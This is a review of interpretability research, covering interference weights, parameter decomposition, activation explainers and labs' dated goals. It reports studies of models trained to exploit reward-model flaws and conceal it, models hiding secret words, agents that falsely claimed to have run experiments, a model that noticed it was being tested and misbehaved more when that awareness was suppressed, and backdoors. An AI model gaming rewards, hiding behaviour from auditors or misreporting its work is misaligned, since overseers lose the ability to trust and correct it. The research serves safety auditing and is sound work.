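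Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in a network small enough that they knew which weights were useful. The network is trained to compress 100 features, each present 2% of the time, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that link a feature to itself serve this task, and the other 9,900 are interference weights. The researchers measured how the loss changed when they removed each weight, and they trained the network a second time from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

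The useful weights are easy to spot in that network. A second network, which represents 128 features with 16 numbers and has a more complicated task, was closer to the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where useful and interference weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues could not find a version in which this overlap persisted through full training, so the toy model only partly reproduces the real difficulty. They describe all of these results as very preliminary.

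### Attempts to filter out interference

Two principled ways to identify an interference weight are to compare it with the weight that a larger network, with room for every feature, would learn, and to remove it and see whether the loss gets worse. Both require checking every pair of features. The 30 million features of the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features.

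They therefore used the toy networks to test substitutes that take less compute, including the weight's size, its average effect on typical inputs, a version of that average that favours large effects on strongly active targets, and how often the connection is used. The substitutes looked much more promising when they measured how much the recovered weights helped the network than when they counted how many useful weights were recovered.

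Anthropic's team has since applied the third substitute to similar-looking features in Claude. They assembled ten groups of three to five features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. Adding each feature's most important downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Corrected virtual weights carry information about a feature's role, but ten groups is a small test and most of the gap to a perfect ranking remains.

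*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) is the most complete analysis so far. It studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting the model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs gave about 331 million weights, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters.

For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model predicts "E" because three paths (the direct one, attention and the feed-forward block) all give it a fairly high score, although each gives its highest score to a different wrong token. Someone reading the weights one at a time would find several connections that make no sense and none that explains the answer by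 itself.

Turner and colleagues scored weights by how much they change the model's output and by whether they improve its predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But a very large number of weights remained. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half helped on average, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. They estimate that it would still take about 8 million weights to provide 90% of the total benefit, almost three times the model's parameter count. They conclude that removing interference is necessary for reading global circuits but not sufficient, and they suspect that the model would look simpler if researchers described it in different units.

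### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for those units in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part $c$ reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, from its input and writes one direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$, to its output. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. A helper network estimates how necessary each part is on each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 (unnecessary) and 1 (essential).

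Training rewards decompositions that need few parts on any one token and use each part on few tokens. It also checks that the unneeded parts really are unneeded, by running the model with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and penalising any change in the output. The values $m_c$ can switch off the unneeded parts fully, partly or not at all, in any combination. A weaker test would switch them all off together, which can hide a mistake. Suppose one part adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5 on the same token. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would call both unneeded. Removing either one alone shows that the model was using them.

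*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws the values $m_c$ at random. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and others later applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) added a search for the most damaging combination of $m_c$. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to decompose a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. It covered all the weight matrices except the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back.

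About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed 205 of them on an average token. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use barely changed, whereas transcoders split their features further as they grew. This matters for a global account because the list of parts seems to depend on the model and not on how many parts the researchers make available. The parts also span attention heads. For example, one pair accounts for attention to the previous token in several heads of the second layer.

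Braun and colleagues measured what the decomposition preserves in pretraining compute, the yardstick that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4.

| What runs | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|
| All parts, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 82% |
| Unneeded parts switched off at random, fully or partly | 27% |
| Only the parts marked as needed | 8% to 12% |

The most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded parts do much more harm than random ones. When an optimiser searched for the worst combination, 20 steps moved the model's predictions moderately far from the original (a KL divergence of 0.83), and 160 steps destroyed the predictions (25). Some of the parts marked as unneeded must therefore matter in combinations that random sampling rarely produces. Braun and colleagues think a faithful decomposition should not have to be completely robust to such a search, but they have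 not settled how much robustness is enough.

Their case studies show why small circuits in general need the stricter test. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Six parts alone raise this to 90%, but they do not fully explain the prediction. Under the worst allowed settings of the other parts, the same six give "her" less than 0.05%, because they do not suppress the computations that favour other words. The graph that holds up better under the search for such settings has 150 parts. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160, and only 95 of the princess graph's parts appear in it at the same position.

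These graphs are still local. Their parts are the same for every input, but each edge summarises a nonlinear interaction as a single number that is valid for one prompt. Nobody can calculate the model's answer from such a graph without running the model. Braun and colleagues consider finding the rules for how parts combine a priority for future work.

### Parameter decomposition in larger models

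VPD's developers called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an Alignment Forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for this to work.

VPD did poorly in its first test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. A language model saw four texts that activated one part and one text that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2, 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing. Raising the threshold for counting a part as active, as Braun and colleagues recommend, didn't help on the two larger models. VPD learns partly from changes in the model's final output, and Cao and colleagues think this signal becomes too indirect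 when many layers separate the matrix from the output.

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) together with a decomposition of the weight matrix, so that each weight part is switched on by one activation feature. It requires the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. The judge succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time on the three models. On Qwen, removing the parts most relevant to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while for VPD it was no more selective than removing random parts.

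Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, and a group with more experience of it might have got better results. ASPD also leaves out VPD's requirement that unneeded parts stay removable in any combination, because adding it gave mixed or worse results. That requirement made VPD's parts candidates for an account of the whole model, so ASPD reaches larger models but supports a weaker claim about what its parts are.

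The Qwen result covers one of the model's roughly 250 matrices. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed completely is GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices they split into 442,368 parts. To connect parts in different layers, they multiply the overlap between one part's writing direction and another's reading direction by how strongly the two are active together. The result is a virtual weight adjusted for how the parts are used on ordinary text, much like Anthropic's. Turner and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to face similar interference, since its parts also pass information through a crowded residual stream.

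### Training models to be readable

Developers can train a model whose weights are easier to interpret, instead of trying to explain a finished one. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which limits interference.

The researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform each of a set of simple tasks. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable, though larger models offer a better trade-off.

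A circuit for one task is still a local explanation, because it doesn't explain how other tasks use the same weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights across all the circuits that use them. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This is closer to a global account than a collection of task circuits is, but many weights remain unexplained.

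Small, easily interpreted circuits can also misrepresent how a model computes its answers. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori that found this in weight-sparse models.

To explain a model that already exists, OpenAI's researchers proposed bridges, linear maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one at each layer. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can switch between the two models at any layer and still predict text well. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to make a corresponding change in the dense one. But the sparse model may compute its activations differently, so its circuit is only a hypothesis about the dense model. Applying the method to a frontier model would also require a sparse model of similar capability.

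The largest model built to be interpretable takes a different approach. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens and can produce several at once. Most of it is an ordinary stack of transformer layers. Before the final step, the researchers inserted a layer that expresses the last activation as a sum of concepts, more than 33,000 of which have labels. The score of each possible output token $y$ is then exactly

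$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}_y) + \text{other terms}$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of labelled concept $k$, $\mathbf{v}_k$ its direction and $\mathbf{w}_y$ the model's output vector for the token. The other terms hold whatever the labelled concepts do not capture. The team built its own labelling system and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of training text.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they project that this share would fall below 1% in a frontier model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison also reflects differences in data and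 training, so the matched runs with and without the layer are better evidence of its effect on performance.

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that interpretability improved with scale on its measures, which include how accurately the model predicts the concepts and how much of the output passes through them. It attributes the cleaner separation of concepts to larger models and the closer match with human concepts to more data. These measures all concern the concept layer, and the transformer layers below it, which determine each concept's strength, remain as opaque as in any other model.

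### How far each route has come

| Route | Largest model | Behaviour covered | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weights | 2.9 million parameters (every weight); selected features in Claude models | All direct connections in a one-layer model | Tens of millions of helpful weights remain after filtering |
| Parameter decomposition | GPT-2 small, about 120 million parameters (all matrices); Qwen3-8B (one matrix) | 8% to 27% of pretraining compute recovered in a 67-million-parameter model | Parts that look unneeded still matter in some combinations |
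| Weight-sparse training | Small research models | Simple tasks, one circuit each | Lost capability, and no proof that a dense model works the same way |
| Concept layer | Steerling-8B, 8 billion parameters | The last step of every prediction | The layers that compute the concepts stay opaque |

The coverage entries are measured in different ways, so they can't be ranked against one another. The methods that work on models with billions of parameters cover only one matrix, a few features or the last step. A separate problem is whether anyone could read a complete account.

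### What a claim about all inputs would require

To show that no input can make a model help with a certain attack, a developer would need an explanation that either covers the whole computation or bounds how much the missing part could change the answer in the worst case. Averages over sample text can't provide such a bound. In VPD, random tests and a deliberate search gave very different results for the same decomposition.

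The developer would also need rules for how the parts interact, instead of edges measured on particular prompts. Steerling-8B's formula is such a rule because it holds exactly for every input, but it covers only one addition at the end of the model. Researchers have no comparable rules, in any model of practical size, for attention patterns and feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinear steps take place.

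The rules would then have to hold on inputs that look nothing like the data researchers developed them on. VPD's estimates of which parts the model needs come from a network trained on ordinary text. The filters for interference weights have the same weakness, because they discard connections that ordinary text rarely uses. In the French example, HTML code and a mention of Belgium add up to 0.88 and activate the "French ending" feature without any French text. That combination may almost never occur in practice, but an attacker can write it on purpose. Interference weights are one suggested cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail.

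Olah and colleagues think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference weights when they ask whether a model is aligned, because these weights are essentially noise and not something the model learned for a purpose. They are not fully convinced, and they say global analysis may be possible only if this is true. Even if it is true, it would not help the developer in the example, who has to rule out inputs designed to exploit the noise.

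## Can people understand explanations this large?

Reading an attribution graph takes a long time. Software prunes the graph, but even for the short acronym prompt, 55 nodes remain at the default settings. A person has to label each feature, sort the features into groups, and draw a diagram of how the groups influence each other. They must then test the diagram as in the Dallas example, by changing whole groups in the original model and measuring the effects. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

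Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, 5,000 such prompts would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. If only a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, as in the Haiku study, that labour would explain about 1,250 prompts. At the same pace, a 500-token reply, which needs one graph per token, would take 1,500 hours. The library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* lets anyone generate graphs for popular open models, but people still have to interpret them.

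### What labels and groups leave out

Labels rest on a small and unrepresentative part of a feature's activity. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 appears about 1,000 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. Someone who reads the 20 strongest examples has seen 2% of them and none of the weaker ones. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who looked more closely at features with crisp labels found that one that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lindsey and colleagues say the labels in their own study are very rough and miss considerable detail.

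Grouping features hides the differences between them. Suppose a "Texas" group contains two features, one that raises the score of "Austin" by 3 and one that lowers it by 2. The diagram shows a single arrow with a strength of 1. Switching off the whole group lowers the score by 1, which confirms the arrow but doesn't reveal that two mechanisms are working against each other. A group can also pass its test because of one member. If a single feature caused the whole effect when the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", the diagram would still include the others.

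Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". Two careful readers could group the same graph differently, and the same experiment might support both versions. A diagram is also easy to believe simply because its steps are ones a person would take. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. The best protection is to test whether an explanation predicts results that its author did not use to write it.

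### Agents that explain circuits

Language models already write most feature labels, and researchers have started using them to explain circuits too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. A compiler turned short programs into the networks' weights, and further training made the networks more realistic. In one network, a feed-forward block marks every "x" in the input, and an attention head then computes the running fraction of "x" tokens.

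The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it runs code to observe the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the proposed role, the agent tries again. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes the component, and states what the whole circuit does. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

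| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the circuit's task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag and an agent that always chose that tag would score 44%. The task scores may also overstate what agents learned from the circuits, since agents could guess some tasks from the examples alone. The descriptions are the strictest of the three tests, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

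The stronger models usually proposed roles that fit their observations. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or ran out of attempts before settling on an explanation. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

These circuits have two components on average and ten at most, far fewer than the 55 nodes of a pruned graph for a short prompt. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. But the agents may have remembered the circuit's published description. Khan and colleagues cite a parallel study by Haklay and colleagues, which found that scoring agents against published expert explanations is vulnerable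 to this problem.

Agents can also misreport their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a system that checks whether an automated study followed its plan, whether its experiments can be rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The system found agents that claimed to have switched off components when their code showed they had not. The speaker said researchers don't yet have tools to evaluate the agents that do the checking.

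### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Another approach skips the circuit. An activation explainer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to answer questions about the original's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ from the original model to the copy's residual stream $\mathbf{h}_i$ after an early layer, scaled to the same length:

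$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The copy was trained on roughly one million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the original model had received, such as to act like a pirate; yes-or-no questions about a text; and requests to reconstruct up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

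Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a second task, finding a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. No oracle had trained on activations from these altered models.

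An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about the model's computation. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. To rule this out, researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked about details like the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They also rarely express uncertainty, because they weren't trained to.

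*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text reconstruction still makes oracles hard to evaluate and identifies problems with two of the three training sources. Its remedies include training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

### Training explanations by reconstruction

Oracles can train only on questions whose answers researchers know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that limit by using a second model as a check. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training lowers the error

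$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this design. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot check an explanation directly, and they count it as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

This objective does not require $z$ to be readable. In some early runs, reconstruction improved while the text became gibberish. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to smaller errors, raised this to between 60% and 80%. To test whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them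 into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The method takes a lot of compute. Raising variance explained from 38% to 71% on the open model Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU-hours (16 H100s for a day and a half). Explaining one activation takes about 500 generated tokens, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

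### Testing explanations on readers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which a language model read the explanations and tried to infer something the researchers already knew about the target model or its input. For three Claude models, the scores rose as training progressed, though not always by much. On one classification test, the reader's accuracy with explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A reader with the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training makes the explanations more informative, but they don't show that the explanations add anything to reading the prompt.

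In a harder test, closer to an auditor's job, the researchers had agents look for the cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned, for instance, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was acting on this. With the autoencoder's explanations, agents succeeded even without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help. The explanations mostly helped agents connect one odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

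Explanations also led to a discovery that people could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses had not.

In all of these experiments, the readers were language models or the researchers. None of the experiments compared how well ordinary auditors predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation.

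### When an explainer invents

Activation explainers make false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of such claims from an autoencoder, and the rate did not fall during training. When the input was about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder named a particular source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varies too much to show whether an individual claim is true.

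Researchers can do this kind of checking only because they have the input text. An explanation may also include the claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which they can't check against any text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer from traces of the input that the situation looks like a test, even if the target model never did. SAEs and linear probes are much simpler and less able to add their own inferences.

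Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims indirectly by varying how much a situation resembled a test. They flagged a transcript if an explanation at any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned being tested. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the rate or left it unchanged. These results support the claim that the explanations track something in the model, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

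Question-answering explainers are easier to mislead because the question suggests an answer. In the same study, rewording a question raised or lowered oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When the researchers asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

### Reading off words the model is disposed to say

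A third method does not train an explainer at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's final layer, at the same position and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

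Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the top-scoring tokens also included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

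The researchers compare these representations to the global workspace theory of the human brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. To test the comparison, they checked whether the model can report this information, bring it to mind on instruction, reason with it, and use it for varied tasks, and whether this information makes up only a small part of the total. One kind of test swaps an activation's components along two word directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

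Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses to the paper. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They note that the paper was still changing while they wrote their response, partly because of their questions.

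The word list comes directly from the activation, without a second language model that could add invented details. But a person still has to turn words like "halfway" and "done" into a claim about what the model is doing. The basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also shows what the model is ready to talk about, which leaves out most of the model's processing.

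### If an AI system does the understanding

All of these methods put an AI system, or a short summary, between people and the computation, and some researchers think that can be enough. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda argued for partial understanding. According to the episode's summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help as long as other techniques fill the gaps. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. Its example is a family doctor, who needs a faithful account of what led to a prediction, in medical terms, but does not need to follow the network's arithmetic. The Russian answers support this view, because a summary written by one model led people to a fault they could confirm for themselves.

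The objection is that someone has to know the summary is faithful. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability is likely to make progress relevant to safety, but perhaps only on problems with well-specified objectives, where software can verify the result. Software can easily measure reconstruction error, but it can't easily verify whether a model is hiding an intention. A survey by Barez and colleagues discusses governance concerns about automated interpretability and possible guardrails.

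People could check a random sample of an explanation's claims. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 claims about a model's circuits. If 1% were false, 300 random checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so 300 checks without an error would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are false. At three hours each, the checks would take 900 hours, or about half a working year for one person. Up to about a hundred claims could still be false, and some of those might be important.

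Sampling also tests only the claims the system made, so it cannot reveal what the system missed or hid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with an implanted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) cannot put the trigger into words, even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

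## What have researchers and laboratories said they would achieve, and by when?

Partial explanations may be good enough for some purposes, but nobody can judge this without first deciding what the explanations should achieve. Anthropic has publicly set two such goals with a date. Most other researchers have described their goals without saying when they expect to reach them.

### Amodei's target for 2027

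In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* also lists this target for the company. Amodei's longer-term aim was a kind of brain scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He bet that interpretability would get that far within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, so the 2027 target presumably describes something less complete.

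The goal is loosely worded. Researchers can't show that a method finds most of the problems in a real model, because they don't know how many there are. "Reliably" has to include a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a method could catch every problem by flagging every model. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

Researchers can avoid the first difficulty by planting the problems themselves. Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which one team trained a model with a known defect and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the defect was. Like the model with the chocolate habit described earlier, it had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. After an open-ended investigation, the auditors were told about one of the model's 52 learned behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but they used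 behavioural tests and searches of the training data as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The game involved a single defect, so it cannot show what share of defects auditors would find. If researchers planted a different defect in each of 20 models, a method that finds only half of all defects would find at least 15 about 2% of the time and at least 14 about 6% of the time. Finding 15 would therefore be good evidence that a method finds "most" defects, and finding 14 would be weaker evidence. The researchers would also need models without defects to count false alarms, and planted defects may be easier or harder to find than ones that training produces by accident.

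The evidence so far consists mostly of individual discoveries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped diagnose several problems, and they confirmed the findings with independent methods. This is progress towards Amodei's target because the audit examined a frontier model, but nobody knows how many problems the audit missed.

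### A roadmap goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic set its second dated goal on 19 February 2026, in a public list of safety commitments; *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the full wording. By 1 October 2026, the company would use interpretability and other techniques to assess its models for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. It aimed for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test its assessments thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

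The company was moderately confident in the interpretability part of this goal and highly confident in the rest. One risk it named was that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model could take longer than the time available before the model's release.

This goal is easier to check than Amodei's because researchers could audit the same models twice, once with behavioural methods only and once with interpretability added, and compare how many known problems each audit finds. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal in its current form while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, include interpretability evidence. It had also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively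 than intended.

So interpretability is in regular use, but the update does not include an estimate of how much it added to behavioural methods. There is some evidence that it can add something. For example, the autoencoder's explanations mentioned suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 never wrote down.

Another goal on the same list had a clear criterion. Anthropic had promised an automated system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the people in its bug bounty programme. The company reported that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and declared the goal complete ahead of schedule. Anthropic chose and judged that comparison itself, but readers can see what it compared.

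Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as it stood on 19 October, contains goals for security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy. None of them mentions interpretability, and the alignment section contains only the notice about the retired goal. The public version is redacted, so the version that employees and the board see may contain more.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda (December 2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would now work directly on problems that stand in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI) going well, choosing those that suit its skills even if the work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability. It would measure progress on proxy tasks. Nanda also called on other researchers in companies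 and universities to do the same.

A proxy task is a test that stands in for a goal too distant or vague to measure. For example, making a model reveal a secret word that its trainers told it to hide is a proxy for finding out what a deceptive model knows. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents such tasks as a way to ground research in results on today's models. His team's comparison of SAEs with linear probes shows why this appeals to him. A team can keep lowering an SAE's reconstruction error for years without learning whether the SAE does a useful job better than a simple classifier.

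One of the post's examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, which made the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey and his team suspicious. The model had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers weakened its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often. They got this safety-relevant result without anything close to a complete account of the model.

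The weakness of this approach is that a proxy can stop measuring what it stands for. Researchers' scores might keep improving because they have found better tricks for extracting planted secret words, even if those tricks fail on a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. The post acknowledges this danger and advises researchers to attack their own proxies, but it gives no procedure for noticing when a proxy has failed.

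### Gao's case for the ambitious programme

Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the opposite in the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand fully how neural networks work, for two main reasons. First, some explanations of a model are hard to tell apart by looking only at its behaviour. An aligned model and one that only pretends to be aligned may give the same answers, but a detailed account of the mechanism could distinguish them. Second, future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and a researcher who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

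Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and see whether the model still performs well, or check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Tigges and colleagues later used a version of the simulation test on single neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and OpenAI's researchers used the necessity and sufficiency test on circuits in weight-sparse models.

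The disagreement is partly about when very capable systems will arrive. If they arrive within two or three years, a method that catches some problems now is more useful than a theory that comes too late. If they take longer, or if simple methods stop working on them, years of work on proxy tasks may produce little that researchers can still use. Neither post can settle the question, because it depends on a forecast about AI in general.

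### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, the team behind attribution graphs made a shift similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully. The team now gives more weight to research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

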